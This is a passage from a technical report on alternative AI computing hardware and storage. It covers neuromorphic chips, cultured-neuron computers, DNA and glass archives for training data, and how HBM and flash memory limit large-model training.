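| Writing an answer | 41.5 tokens a second, 0.4 joules each | About 13 tokens a second, 10 joules each |
| Reading a 16,000-token prompt | 6,632 tokens a second, 3.7 millijoules each | 84,600 tokens a second, 0.9 millijoules each |

The Loihi figures are preliminary estimates. Loihi 2 compares well with an H100 at generating text because an H100 serving a single user leaves most of its capacity unused. Processing a long prompt is more like training, since the chip can handle many tokens at once, and on that task the H100 was 13 times faster than Loihi 2 and used a quarter of the energy.

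Later work has improved on the estimates for generating text. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) cites savings of up to ten times against small GPUs made for robots and other devices, and *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) describes a language model running across several Loihi 2 chips. Other published savings look too high. *SpikeBill* (2026) simulated three pulse-based language or vision models and found they would need at least 10 to 26 times as much energy on Loihi 2 as their designers reported, mostly because every pulse makes the chip read a weight from memory.

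SpiNNaker2, from universities in Dresden and Manchester, is more flexible because its 152 small processors can run either pulsing networks or ordinary ones. In *Language Modeling on a SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic Chip*, Nazeer, Schöne and Mukherji (2023) ran the first language model on a neuromorphic chip. It matched an LSTM, a type of model common before today's designs.

*The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026) reports that SpiNNaker2 reaches 2.7 trillion operations a second per watt on ordinary 8-bit arithmetic. The H100 reaches about 2.9 trillion at its peak. A SpiNNaker2 system could grow to 10 million processors, but it would match only about 150 H100s for this kind of work. To gain more from SpiNNaker2, developers need models in which most neurons stay inactive, and they would have to train those models with different software from what they use now.

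### Living neurons

In 2022 the Australian startup Cortical Labs and its academic partners reported that neurons in a dish had learned to play the video game Pong (Kagan, Kitchen et al., *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world*). In the experiment, called DishBrain, they grew about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a chip covered with electrodes. Electrical pulses signalled the ball's position to the cells, and software moved the paddle up or down depending on which of two regions of the culture was more active. The cells received a predictable signal after a hit and four seconds of random stimulation after a miss. The researchers expected the cells to change their activity in ways that made the random stimulation less common.

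Rallies became longer over a 20-minute session. The researchers saw no improvement in dishes without cells, in a simulation with a randomly moving paddle, or in cultures that controlled the paddle without information about the ball. Cultures that could sense the ball but received no feedback after a miss did not improve either. These controls are good evidence that feedback changed the cells' behavior. But the rallies stayed short, and Pong requires only a few numbers as input and one as output.

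Much of the criticism concerned the word "sentience". Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues argued in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (2023) that the experiment did not justify calling the cultures sentient or intelligent. Their objection leaves open whether the cells learned, which is what matters for computing.

Cortical Labs now sells a self-contained computer, the CL1, for about $35,000. It feeds the neurons, controls their temperature and gases, and removes waste, which keeps them usable for up to six months, according to Notebookcheck. Notebookcheck reports 800,000 neurons per unit, while Tom's Hardware's *Human brain cells set to power two new data centers* reports 200,000. DataCentreNews UK's *Cortical Labs CL1 commercial milestone after AUD $245k grant* (2026) reports that customers can also rent access online and program the cells through a public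 interface. In February 2026 the company showed neurons playing the more complex game Doom, according to ARY News' *Human Brain Cell Computers to Power Energy Efficient Data Centers* (2026).

The company has 120 units at a prototype data center in Melbourne and plans about 1,000 in Singapore. It told Information Age that the technology is "not meant to replace traditional silicon" and could suit robots and drones (*This Melbourne data centre runs on human brain cells*). Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) describes the technology as years or decades away from challenging mainstream chips.

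The Swiss company FinalSpark rents out remote access to organoids, small balls of human brain tissue with about 10,000 neurons each. *Open and remotely accessible Neuroplatform for research in wetware computing* (Jordan, Kutter and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which each of 16 organoids touches eight electrodes and lives for about 100 days.

Supporters often point out that a human brain runs on about 20 watts. A CL1 draws 30 watts, by the account of Capital Brief's *Cortical Labs launches first human brain cell data centre*, with a tiny fraction of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Using the lower cell count:

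86 billion ÷ 200,000 = 430,000 units

430,000 × 30 watts = 13 megawatts

Larger cultures could share pumps and electronics, so this is not a lower bound. But cultures lack a brain's blood vessels, which keep thick tissue alive, and its specialized regions, which evolution and years of growth have wired together.

Engineers also have no way to calculate how each connection between neurons in a culture should change to train a language model, or to set a connection to a chosen strength. Even if a culture could take in 100 tokens a second, it would receive about 1.6 billion in six months, a ten-thousandth of Llama 3.1's training data. People learn language from far fewer words, but they use a whole brain to do it. Nobody can save a checkpoint of a culture either, so anything it had learned would be lost when the cells died.

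### Scale and production

| Approach | Hardware for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B | Software | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic | About 760,000 Z1 chips | Extropic needs new models; Normal wants to run existing ones | Z1 early access in 2027 |
| Reversible | No AI processor yet | Could run ordinary arithmetic | Test chips |
| Brain-inspired | About 26,000 Loihi 2 chips | Needs adapted models | Research systems |
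| Living neurons | No known method | Simple games through a programming interface | 120 units in Melbourne |

The Z1 figure assumes that each weight uses four connections between pbits, as in Extropic's design, and that a model with so few connections per neuron would still work. The Loihi figure is scaled up from 24 chips for 370 million parameters.

Extropic has the best argument on production. Extropic (2026) says its chips do not need the newest factories, so they would not compete with Nvidia for advanced wafers. It also says the chips store their weights on the chip instead of in HBM. The US Department of Commerce has signed a non-binding letter of intent to give the company up to $75 million, partly to move production to an American factory. Extropic's planned 2027 cluster of a billion pbits would contain about 3,700 Z1 chips, half a percent of the number in the table.

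## The case for storing AI data in DNA or glass

DNA is a very compact way to store information. Several companies want to use synthetic DNA or glass for archival storage, which holds data that people write once, keep for years and seldom read. AI developers have plenty of such data, including old checkpoints, raw video and records of what they trained their models on.

### The trouble with disks and tape

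Most large archives use magnetic tape because it costs the least per terabyte. Supporters of DNA and glass argue that tape and hard disks will not keep up with the growth of data. *Direct-Readout Optical Archival Storage in Fused Silica Using QR Microstructures* cites an IDC forecast of 394 zettabytes (394 billion terabytes) of data worldwide by 2028. The forecast includes a lot of data that nobody keeps, so it overstates the need for storage. But SNIA, a trade association that sets storage standards, reports in its *DNA Data Storage Technology Review* (2025) that disks and tapes are gaining capacity more slowly than before.

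Tapes and disks wear out, and manufacturers stop making the drives that read them, so owners copy their archives to new media every 5 to 10 years. Some large archives have to start the next round of copying almost as soon as they finish the last. In National Geographic's *DNA could revolutionize how we store our data*, Varun Mehta, who runs the DNA storage company Atlas, compares this to painting the Golden Gate Bridge.

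DNA and glass could last for centuries and need no power to retain data. Tape on a shelf needs no power either, but tape libraries need climate control and robots. Richard Black, who led Microsoft's research on glass storage, told Physics World that archives want media that can survive "benign neglect". He argues that with glass, owners pay mainly to write and read data, and very little for each year they keep it.

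DNA can also store data extremely densely. An older estimate in Scientific American, close to the theoretical limit, is that a ping-pong ball of DNA could hold 33 zettabytes. In Blocks and Files' *DNA Data Storage*, Philipp Antkowiak, a consultant who wrote his doctoral thesis on the subject, more realistically expects hundreds of petabytes per cubic centimeter, at least a thousand times less than the older estimate. Even at that density, a cubic centimeter of DNA could replace thousands of current LTO-10 tape cartridges, which hold 40 terabytes each according to TechRadar's *After nearly 10 years, Twist Bioscience spin-off plans Terabyte-scale DNA storage*.

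### How DNA storage works

DNA is a chain made from four kinds of base, A, C, G and T. The simplest code uses each base to store two bits, with A for 00, C for 01, G for 10 and T for 11. A computer stores the letters "AI" as 01000001 01001001, which becomes CAACCAGC. Repeated bases such as AA cause errors, so some codes never use the same base twice in a row. That leaves three choices for each base, which then carries 1.58 bits instead of 2.

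Software cuts the data into short pieces because long strands are hard to make. In the usual chemical process, a machine washes the next base over the growing strands, and a chemical cap on that base stops a second one from attaching. The machine then removes the cap and repeats the cycle. SNIA puts the success rate at over 99.5 percent per step, but the failures add up. At exactly 99.5 percent, the share of 300-base strands with no failure is:

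0.995^300 = 22 percent

Most strands are therefore shorter than 300 bases. Some of those bases have to identify the strand. In an example from SNIA, two 20-base tags mark the file and a 20-base index gives the strand's place in it. That leaves 240 bases, or 60 bytes, for data.

A synthesis chip makes many different DNA strands at once, each at its own spot and in many copies. About one base in a hundred is wrong, so the software adds redundant data so that it can later reconstruct damaged or missing strands.

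The finished DNA has to stay dry because water causes most of the damage. Manufacturers dry it and seal it in steel capsules, silica particles or other materials. SNIA expects DNA kept this way to last several decades to centuries at room temperature, based largely on tests that speed up aging with heat.

To retrieve one file, a laboratory takes a sample and adds short pieces of DNA that match the file's tags. Enzymes copy only the strands with those tags until they far outnumber the others, which takes one to two hours.

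A sequencing machine then reads the copies. The most common type builds a matching strand and photographs a colored label on each base as it attaches. It can take several hours and gets about 0.1 percent of the bases wrong. Nanopore machines pull a strand through a tiny hole and measure how the bases change an electric current. They read a strand in seconds but get about 6 percent wrong. Software compares many reads of each strand, corrects the remaining errors and converts the bases back to bits.

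Reading is by far the faster half of the process. SNIA puts the speed of Illumina's fastest sequencing machine at about 12 megabytes a second. DNA writers manage about 100 megabytes a day, while a tape drive writes about 400 megabytes a second:

400 × 86,400 ÷ 100 = about 350,000

It would take about 350,000 DNA writers to keep up with one tape drive.

### Three companies

**Atlas Data Storage** builds DNA strands base by base on its own chips. Twist Bioscience, which makes DNA for biologists, spun the company off in May 2025 with $155 million in funding. Atlas claims that its first product, Eon 100, stores data 1,000 times as densely as tape (Live Science, *This new DNA storage system can fit 10 billion songs*). By October 2026 it was offering early access to 100-terabyte capsules and planned to make 50-petabyte ones (Udinmwen, 2026, *Tiny DNA capsules could one day hold 50 PB each*).

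Atlas has not published a price or a write speed, and a capsule's capacity gives little idea of how fast Atlas can fill it. TechRadar described the company's earlier prototypes as working at gigabyte scale.

**Biomemory**, a French company, assembles strands from ready-made blocks of DNA. A single base carries at most 2 bits, while a block chosen from, for example, 256 kinds carries 8, so writing the same data takes fewer steps. However, the strands are longer and so store data less densely. In March 2026 Biomemory bought the assets of Catalog, an American company that also used prefabricated DNA, according to LeMagIT's *L’archivage sur ADN de Biomemory franchit l’étape commerciale* (2026).

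Biomemory's first commercial service, DNA Shield, stores small, critical records such as encryption keys. Customers encrypt the data, and the company keeps the DNA offline. *Biomemory launches DNA Shield for offline data protection* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Biomemory gave neither a price nor the number of users.

Olivier Lauvray, who is in charge of industrialization at Biomemory, described the company's longer-term plans in TechRadar's *We intend to launch our first end-to-end commercial DNA Data Storage solutions*. He expects a machine that fits in a data center rack in 2030 or 2031, and projects an eventual cost of a few dollars per terabyte. He estimates that the stored DNA will last 50 to 150 years, whereas Atlas claims thousands of years.

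**BioCompute** aims to avoid making new strands for each file by marking reusable DNA templates with enzymes and reading the marks with nanopores. The company says it has written data for $1 per megabyte and is aiming for $1 per terabyte, a millionth of that, according to The Next Web's *The data storage crisis has a biological fix*. Its published account does not include the write speed.

### How glass storage works

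Microsoft's Project Silica, which ran from 2017 to 2025, produced the most detailed results on glass. Microsoft Research's *Project Silica’s advances in glass storage technology* describes a laser that fires pulses lasting femtoseconds, or millionths of a billionth of a second, into a plate 2 millimeters thick. The light is intense enough to alter the glass only at the focal point, where it changes a tiny spot called a voxel. The machine can write hundreds of layers by moving the focal point.

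Microsoft's older voxels change how the glass affects polarized light, and they need fused silica, an expensive and very pure glass. Its newer "phase voxels" change how much the glass slows the light. The laser can make each phase voxel with a single pulse, and the method works in borosilicate glass, which is used in oven doors.

To read a plate, a microscope with a camera photographs the layers. Neighboring voxels blur together, so a machine learning model decodes the value of each one. A reader for phase voxels needs one camera, while earlier readers needed three or four.

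The simpler method holds less data. Capacity falls from 4.8 terabytes per plate to 2, according to Black (2026), in *Project Silica*, although he says the cheaper glass still costs less per terabyte. Writing is slow with the larger format. TechRadar's *Microsoft's latest glass storage breakthrough promises to hold data for 10,000 years* reports that a full 4.8-terabyte plate takes more than 18 days:

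4.8 million megabytes ÷ (18 × 86,400 seconds) = about 3 megabytes a second

Writing data to glass with a laser is about 130 times slower than writing with a tape drive but about 2,700 times faster than writing with a DNA writer. Microsoft has shown at laboratory scale that several laser beams can write close together in the same plate, which should raise the speed.

Microsoft estimates that the data will last more than 10,000 years, based on experiments that heat the glass. Heat makes the voxels fade faster, so researchers can measure the fading at several high temperatures and calculate how slow it would be at room temperature. This is good evidence that the voxels are stable, but a plate could still break or get lost.

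Microsoft has completed the research and published it for others to use, but has not announced a product. Two smaller companies are trying to commercialize related methods. SPhotonix builds on work at the University of Southampton, as Microsoft's project did. Optica's *High-Speed Laser Writing Method Could Pack 500 Terabytes of Data* (2021) describes a glass disc the size of a CD that could in theory hold 500 terabytes, though the researchers had written only a few gigabytes. Cerabyte, a German company, instead uses lasers to punch tiny holes in a thin ceramic coating on the surface of a glass sheet, and reads the pattern with a camera.

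### The price of archiving a training corpus

Suppose a developer wants to archive a training corpus of 30 trillion tokens, almost twice as many as Llama 3.1 used, with 4 bytes for each token:

30 trillion × 4 bytes = 120 terabytes, or 120 million megabytes

Antkowiak puts the cost of writing DNA at about $100 per megabyte, so writing the corpus would cost about $12 billion, more than Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. At BioCompute's claimed $1 per megabyte, it would cost $120 million, nearly as much as the $140 million cost of renting H100s for a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

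The same corpus fits on four large hard drives or three tapes. Antkowiak says DNA costs more than 2.5 million times as much as tape, which implies that tape costs about $40 per terabyte. At that price, three tapes would cost about $4,800.

| Storage | Write speed of one device | Time to write the corpus | Pieces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA | 100 megabytes a day | 3,300 years | 2 Atlas capsules |
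| Project Silica glass | 3 megabytes a second | 450 days | 25 plates |
| Hard drives | 300 megabytes a second | 4.6 days | 4 drives of 30 terabytes |
| Tape | 400 megabytes a second | 3.5 days | 3 cartridges |

The DNA figure comes from SNIA's 2025 review, and newer chips may be much faster. imec's *Next Generation, Permanent DNA-based data storage for the AI Age* (2026) puts Atlas's technology at hundreds of gigabytes per cycle. If a chip ran one cycle a day and wrote 300 gigabytes each time, it would need 400 days to write the corpus, slightly less time than a glass writer would. Nobody outside the company has published a test at that speed.

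Reading the corpus back would also be slow. At 12 megabytes a second, one sequencing machine would take 116 days to read every strand once. Reading each strand ten times to correct errors would take more than three years. Training requires far faster storage, so the developer would have to copy the archive to ordinary drives first.

### What it would take to compete with tape

DNA would have to cost $40 per terabyte, or 0.004 cents per megabyte, to match the initial price of tape. Supporters consider this comparison unfair because the owner of a tape archive has to keep buying new tapes. If the owner replaced them every five years for a century, the tapes would cost:

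20 × $40 = $800 per terabyte

To match tape, DNA would therefore have to become 125,000 times cheaper than Antkowiak's $100, or 1,250 times cheaper than BioCompute's $1. Tape costs more than this comparison assumes once the labor and equipment for copying are included. But tape will probably get cheaper, and an owner can invest the money for later replacements until it is needed.

The medium's long life cannot make up for its current price. Writing the corpus at $1 per megabyte would cost $120 million. The same money would buy 25,000 sets of tapes, enough to replace the tapes every five years for 125,000 years.

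Antkowiak thinks writing data has to cost less than $1 per megabyte before DNA storage can leave the laboratory. His own figures imply that if costs fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, DNA would still be 250 to 2,500 times as expensive as tape, although he writes that it would be only two to three times as expensive.

Other technologies have had similarly large price falls. Flash memory cost around $1,000 per megabyte in the late 1980s and became about 10,000 times cheaper by the mid-2000s. If the price of writing DNA fell at the same rate, it would take about 19 years to drop from $1 per megabyte to today's tape price, or about 27 years from $100. Reading DNA has become almost a million times cheaper since the early 2000s, helped by public money for the Human Genome Project. Antkowiak proposes a similar public program for writing DNA, since investors have put only about $1.4 billion into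 the field since 2012. Nearly 80 percent of that went to two companies that mainly make DNA for biologists.

Glass is much closer than DNA to competing with tape. A machine that takes 18 days per plate can write about 97 terabytes a year, or 490 in five years of continuous use. To match tape's price of $40 per terabyte, the machine could cost at most about $19,500, even if the glass were free. To match tape's cost of $800 per terabyte over a century, it could cost about $390,000. Industrial femtosecond lasers generally cost between those two amounts, so glass might already make sense for an owner certain to keep the data for a hundred years.

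Microsoft also looked into DNA storage and gave it up. According to TechRadar, Black said of DNA's density that "it's not clear that that's in any way relevant." Lauvray replies that Microsoft judged the technology too early and that it has since matured. John Colgrove, a co-founder of the storage company Everpure, has also questioned whether DNA will deliver its promised benefits (Fay, 2026, *Everpure founder Colgrove takes glass half full approach to future archive technologies*).

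Black is right about most AI archives today. A company with an exabyte (a million terabytes) of data needs 25,000 cartridges, which fit in a couple of large tape libraries. Density would matter more to a company with hundreds of exabytes or very little space.

### What AI developers could store

Old model checkpoints are one kind of AI data that could be stored in DNA or glass. In a statement in StorageNewsletter, Atlas's founder, Bill Banyai, lists "data preservation for AI models" among the uses of its product. The parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. A Silica machine could write them on part of one plate in three days. One DNA writer at SNIA's speed would take 22 years, and the job would cost $810,000 at $1 per megabyte. A checkpoint used to restart training is several times larger because it also contains the state of the training process. A developer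 might keep one or two checkpoints of each retired model for researchers or courts, but would have little reason to keep the thousands from the middle of a run.

A million hours of raw video at 5 megabits a second takes up about 2.25 petabytes. That would fill 57 tapes costing about $90,000, or about 470 glass plates that one Silica machine would take 23 years to write. DNA will be too expensive at this scale until its price falls enormously.

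**Scientific archives** have lasting value, and some could become training data for future models. But they can be huge. The Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope under construction, will need to archive about 700 petabytes a year. *Microsoft's new 10,000-year data storage medium* calculates that this would take more than 140,000 plates and over 600 Silica machines, even if each machine used many more lasers than it does now. At the current speed, it would take about 7,200.

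Legal records are the best match for what DNA storage can do now. Black describes glass as immutable, and Nature Asia's *Glass offers a clear method for long-term data storage* (2026) lists legal data among the likely uses of glass. A developer facing a copyright lawsuit might need to prove what a model had trained on. It could keep the training corpus on tape and store only a cryptographic hash in DNA. The hash is a 32-byte fingerprint that would no longer match if anybody altered the corpus.

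The first DNA archives are similarly small. For the 250th anniversary of the United States in 2026, the Library of Congress and the University of Washington stored digital copies of items from the library's collections in DNA, inside a metal vial about as long as a pencil eraser. The vial holds about a gigabyte. Writing that much would cost about $100,000 at Antkowiak's price. SNIA expects DNA to come into use for archives between 2028 and 2030, according to Blocks and Files' *SNIA tech review maps road to commercial DNA storage*.

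### Synthesis chips, reagents and lasers

DNA writers need chips with far more synthesis spots. In 2022 Twist reported a chip with about 100 million spots that could write a gigabyte per run, so writing the training corpus would take 120,000 runs. IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, projected that chips would reach nearly 100 billion spots by 2027. If each spot wrote the same amount of data, such a chip would write about a terabyte per run and finish the corpus in about 120 runs.

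SNIA warns that current devices are close to the limits of chip area and spot size, so DNA writers may need to combine several chips. Smaller spots also produce fewer copies of each strand and more errors. Atlas has partnered with imec, a Belgian chip research center, to develop better chips, and the two say throughput has to rise by several orders of magnitude. At least at first, making DNA writers would not require the EUV machines used to make AI processors. The electrodes in one array from Microsoft and the University of Washington were 650 nanometers wide, a size that much older factories can produce.

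The chemicals are another obstacle. The standard process uses acetonitrile, a toxic and flammable solvent, and manufacturers find its chemicals hard to reuse. Enzymes can build DNA in water instead, with waste clean enough to go down a drain. In 2026, a Harvard team showed a silicon chip that does this at many spots in parallel, though Sandle (2026) calls it an early-stage demonstration in *Silicon chips learn to write DNA*. Biomemory also uses enzymes, and Lauvray says its costs depend mainly on mass-producing the enzymes and the DNA blocks.

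For glass, Black considers the path to a commercial product "gated only by the laser". The plates are cheap and already hold enough data, since he thinks an archive gains little from more than a terabyte per plate. The important measure is how many megabytes per second a machine can write per dollar of its price. Live Science's *Microsoft can now store data for 10,000 years on everyday glass* lists better lasers among the next steps. A laser system that wrote ten times as fast for the same price would cut the machine's cost per terabyte written to a tenth and let one machine write the 120-terabyte corpus in 45 days.

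## Whether archives or working memory limit training

Training depends far more on fast working memory than on archives. A 29-day run on a corpus of 30 trillion tokens reads only about 48 megabytes a second, which one hard drive can supply. But the processors need many terabytes a second from the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them, and HBM has been scarce since 2025.

### The storage layers

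Fast memory is expensive and holds little, so computers combine several kinds. SRAM sits on the processor and usually uses six transistors per bit. DRAM, used in both HBM and ordinary memory, needs only one transistor and a tiny capacitor per bit, but the capacitor's charge leaks, so the chip has to keep refreshing it. Flash traps charge well enough to keep data without power. Disks and tape store data magnetically and have to move a part to reach it.

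The SRAM figures below come from Nvidia's specifications for its Groq 3 chip, and the HBM figures from its specifications for the Rubin processor. The figures for ordinary memory and flash come from *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026).

| Layer | Capacity of one device | Speed | Delay before data arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM on a processor | 0.5 gigabytes | 150 terabytes a second | A few nanoseconds |
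| HBM on a processor | 288 gigabytes | 19.2 terabytes a second | 10 to 100 nanoseconds |
| Ordinary memory module | 64 gigabytes | 51 gigabytes a second | 10 to 100 nanoseconds |
| Flash drive | 4 terabytes | 4 gigabytes a second | Tens of microseconds |
| Hard drive | 30 terabytes | 0.3 gigabytes a second | About 10 milliseconds |
| Tape cartridge | 40 terabytes | 0.4 gigabytes a second | A minute or more |

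### Saving a trillion-parameter model

During training, a model takes up much more space than its parameters alone. A common arrangement uses 2 bytes for each parameter, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the parameter, and 8 for two running averages that the update rule needs:

1 trillion × (2 + 2 + 4 + 8) bytes = 16 terabytes

Leaving out the gradients and the less precise copy cuts a checkpoint to 12 terabytes, but 16 is a safe figure for planning. One flash drive would take over an hour to save 16 terabytes, and a thousand drives would take 4 seconds if they wrote as fast as they read. A Project Silica glass writer would need two months.

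At the failure rate of Meta's cluster, 100,000 chips would have a failure about every 1,800 seconds, so the run has to save often. A standard rule gives the interval between saves that wastes the least time:

√(2 × 4 seconds to save × 1,800 seconds between failures) = 120 seconds

The cluster would lose about 3 percent of its time to saving and another 3 percent to repeating work after failures. With a thousand hard drives instead of flash, each save would take 53 seconds and the total time lost would rise to about 24 percent.

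Developers can do better than either by first copying the checkpoint to the servers' ordinary memory. If 12,500 servers share the 16 terabytes, each copies only 1.3 gigabytes, which takes a fraction of a second. Training then continues while the servers write the copies to flash in the background. A hundred checkpoints take up only 1.6 petabytes, which fits on 40 tapes. Training therefore needs storage that is fast for a few seconds at a time, and a large cluster can include plenty of it.

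### Keeping the model in HBM

The chips must hold the same 16 terabytes in working memory while they train. With 288 gigabytes of HBM each:

16,000 ÷ 288 = 55.6, or at least 56 chips

That leaves almost no room for working data, mainly activations, the results that the forward pass produces and the backward pass reuses. *SSDTrain* (Wu, Park and colleagues, 2024) puts activations at about 80 percent of the memory used in training recent language models. At that share, training the model would take 80 terabytes of memory, or 278 chips. Four of Nvidia's Rubin racks, each with 72 processors and 20.7 terabytes of HBM, would be enough.

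A cluster of 100,000 such chips has 28,800 terabytes of HBM, so a trillion-parameter model fits easily. Each processor needs its own HBM, so the supply of HBM limits large training runs mainly by restricting how many processors companies can finish. More HBM per chip also makes training somewhat more efficient, since the chip can process more text at once and has to recalculate fewer activations.

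### How HBM is built

An HBM stack consists of up to 16 DRAM chips, ground very thin and piled on a base chip that handles communication. Vertical wires through holes in the silicon connect the layers. The stack sits next to the processor, so thousands of short wires can carry data between them in parallel.

A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, partly because the holes and the extra circuits for moving data leave less room for memory cells. Stacking also wastes good chips, because one faulty layer can ruin the whole stack. If each of 16 layers had a 99 percent chance of surviving, only 85 percent of the stacks would work.

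Ordinary memory would save wafers but starve the processor. Data can enter a processor only along its edges, and Patel compares what fits along about 13 millimeters of edge. An HBM4 stack delivers about 2.5 terabytes a second there, and ordinary DDR5 memory delivers 64 to 128 gigabytes. At 8-bit precision, a Rubin processor has to perform about 900 operations on each byte from HBM to stay busy:

17.5 × 10^15 operations ÷ 19.2 × 10^12 bytes = about 900

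With DDR5 along the same edges, it would have to perform about 18,000 to 36,000. Training reuses each parameter for thousands of tokens, so it would slow down less than inference, but the activations would still have to move in and out.

HBM4, which arrived in 2026, doubles the number of data connections per stack from 1,024 to 2,048. At 8 gigabits a second each, they carry about 2 terabytes a second, up from 1.25 for the previous generation. The maximum capacity of a stack grows from 48 to 64 gigabytes. HBM4 also lets customers put their own circuits in the base chip.

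Rubin, the first big product to use HBM4, has faster memory than the B300 but the same capacity, 288 gigabytes. CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* reported an earlier Nvidia figure of 22 terabytes a second for Rubin's memory speed, but Nvidia now lists 19.2.

HBM4 does not reduce the wafer area that memory needs, and progress in DRAM has slowed. Ma and Patterson point out that the capacity of a DRAM chip used to quadruple every three to six years, but the latest fourfold gain will take more than ten years. The price of HBM per gigabyte rose 35 percent between 2023 and 2025, while ordinary DDR4 memory became cheaper until the shortage of 2026.

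### Five candidates to relieve HBM

| Technology | Sponsor | Main specification | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth flash | Sandisk and SK Hynix | 512 gigabytes a stack, read at 1.6 terabytes a second | Samples in 2027, mass production in 2028 |
| DRAM with cells stacked in three dimensions | The large DRAM makers | More bits from each wafer; no firm figures yet | About 2030 or the early 2030s |
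| Memory shared between machines | An industry consortium, CXL | About 64 gigabytes a second each way per link | On sale |
| Computing inside memory chips | Samsung, SK Hynix and UPMEM | 5 to 10 times the usual bandwidth per watt | Chips exist; no date for large language models |
| Models in on-chip memory | Cerebras | 44 gigabytes a wafer at 43,200 terabytes a second | On sale; next wafer in 2027 |

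**High-bandwidth flash (HBF)** stacks flash chips in a package about the size of an HBM stack. StorageReview's *Sandisk Tapes Out Its First HBF Memory Die* reports that Sandisk finished designing its first chip in August 2026. The company still has to manufacture it, stack it, and test its heat and wear. In 2025, Sandisk promised samples for the second half of 2026, so the schedule has already slipped. Later generations should reach 1 terabyte and then 1.5 terabytes per stack.

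A read from HBF takes microseconds to start and returns at least 4,096 bytes, compared with 32 for HBM. HBF works well when software can request data before it is needed, as it can when running a model's layers in order. In Sandisk's simulation, HBF performed within 2.2 percent of HBM with unlimited capacity when reading the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B. Sandisk also says four processors with HBF generated as many tokens as eight with HBM. It has not published the speeds behind that comparison or any measurements on finished hardware.

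Google has joined the group that sets the HBF standard, and Patterson now advises it. TrendForce's *Sandisk Reportedly Tapes Out First HBF Product* (2026) says Nvidia has announced no plans to use HBF. Without Nvidia, HBF could free only a modest amount of HBM, and hardly any before 2028.

**Three-dimensional DRAM** would put several layers of cells on one chip, whereas HBM stacks separate chips. Before that, memory makers plan to shrink each cell's area from six times the square of the smallest feature a factory can print to four times, which would fit up to 50 percent more cells in the same area.

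**Shared memory** lets a processor use DRAM in another box. The CXL standard allows this, but a current link is about 300 times slower than Rubin's HBM. Sharing works better inside a rack, where Nvidia connects two Rubin processors to each Vera CPU and its ordinary memory at up to 1.8 terabytes a second. One rack can have 54 terabytes of this memory, enough to hold the 12 terabytes of precise parameters and running averages, which a developer could read and rewrite in about half a second at each training step. Keeping them there is the most practical way to save HBM today, although ordinary DRAM is also in short supply.

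**Computing inside memory chips** avoids moving data by placing small digital processors next to the memory cells, unlike analog arrays, which multiply within the cells. Software has to split the model into pieces that fit in memory banks of 32 to 64 megabytes. Llama 3.1 405B, at 2 bytes per parameter, would need at least 12,700 pieces, and a neural network's layers must constantly exchange results. Ma and Patterson prefer to put the processor on a separate chip directly under or beside the memory, such as HBM's base chip. Each piece could then be 16 to 32 gigabytes, so Llama would need 26 to 51. Such a stack is difficult to cool, and they propose it for inference.

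**Cerebras** makes each processor from a whole wafer and fills much of it with SRAM. Holding the full 16 terabytes in SRAM would take 364 wafers. For training, Cerebras therefore uses weight streaming, which keeps the parameters in an external memory unit and sends them to the wafer one layer at a time. The wafer returns the gradients, and the external unit updates the parameters.

Cerebras and Sandia National Laboratories trained a trillion-parameter model on a single CS-3 system and then on 16. The systems could hold the model but not train it quickly. At Cerebras's listed peak speed of 1.25 × 10^17 operations a second, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 25 years on one CS-3 and about a year and a half on 16.

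The newer CS-4 still has 44 gigabytes of SRAM per wafer, and adding more would mean fewer processor cores because the wafer has no room left. Gear Live describes the CS-4 as a machine for serving models rather than training them. Cerebras plans to add stacked DRAM to the later CS-6, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras lays out the future of wafer-scale AI*. In December 2026 Nvidia announced that it would combine its processors with Cerebras wafers for inference. These wafers do not use HBM, but they are made in the same advanced logic factories as other AI chips.

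### Could flash hold a model during training?

Flash can hold far more than HBM, but it is slow to write and wears out. To change one bit, a flash chip has to erase and rewrite a whole block. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Flash Getting Stacked High-Bandwidth Version*, Jongsin Yun of Siemens EDA says flash cells usually survive thousands of writes. Some products reach 10,000, and a few reach 100,000. The endurance of HBF is still unknown.

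A long training run has hundreds of thousands of steps and updates the parameters at every step. If the 29-day run had a million steps, a rough estimate of the number for Llama 3.1, each step would take 2.5 seconds. Flash memory full of parameters would then be rewritten 10,000 times in seven hours and 100,000 times in less than three days.

A developer could spread the wear over more flash. With cells that survive 10,000 writes, the 12 terabytes of precise parameters and running averages would need 100 times their size in flash, or about 300 drives. But each step would read and rewrite all 12 terabytes, which would take 300 drives 20 seconds, eight times as long as the step itself. *GreedySnake* (2025) identifies this traffic as the main bottleneck when flash holds the training state. More drives would make this faster, but moving the data to flash would free only 12 of the cluster's 28,800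 terabytes of HBM.

Flash is more useful to someone with too few chips, though the extra capacity doesn't make up for the missing processors. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) describes ZeRO-Infinity, which moves the training state to ordinary memory and flash and can fit a model with 32 trillion parameters on 512 of Nvidia's old V100 processors. Even at their peak speed, those processors would take about 1,500 years to train it on as much text as was used for Llama 3.1.

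The best evidence for flash in training comes from Wu and colleagues, who moved activations instead of parameters. Their software writes activations to drives during the forward pass and fetches them just before the backward pass needs them. It reduced peak activation memory by up to 47 percent without slowing training. They tested it on two processors with Intel Optane drives, whose memory tolerates many more writes than flash. They calculated that wear on ordinary flash drives would be acceptable, partly because the software writes activations in large, continuous blocks. A developer could use the freed HBM to process more text at once, but nobody has shown this gain on a large cluster.

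Saving checkpoints causes little wear on flash by comparison. Saving 16 terabytes every two minutes for 29 days would fill each of the thousand drives only about 80 times.

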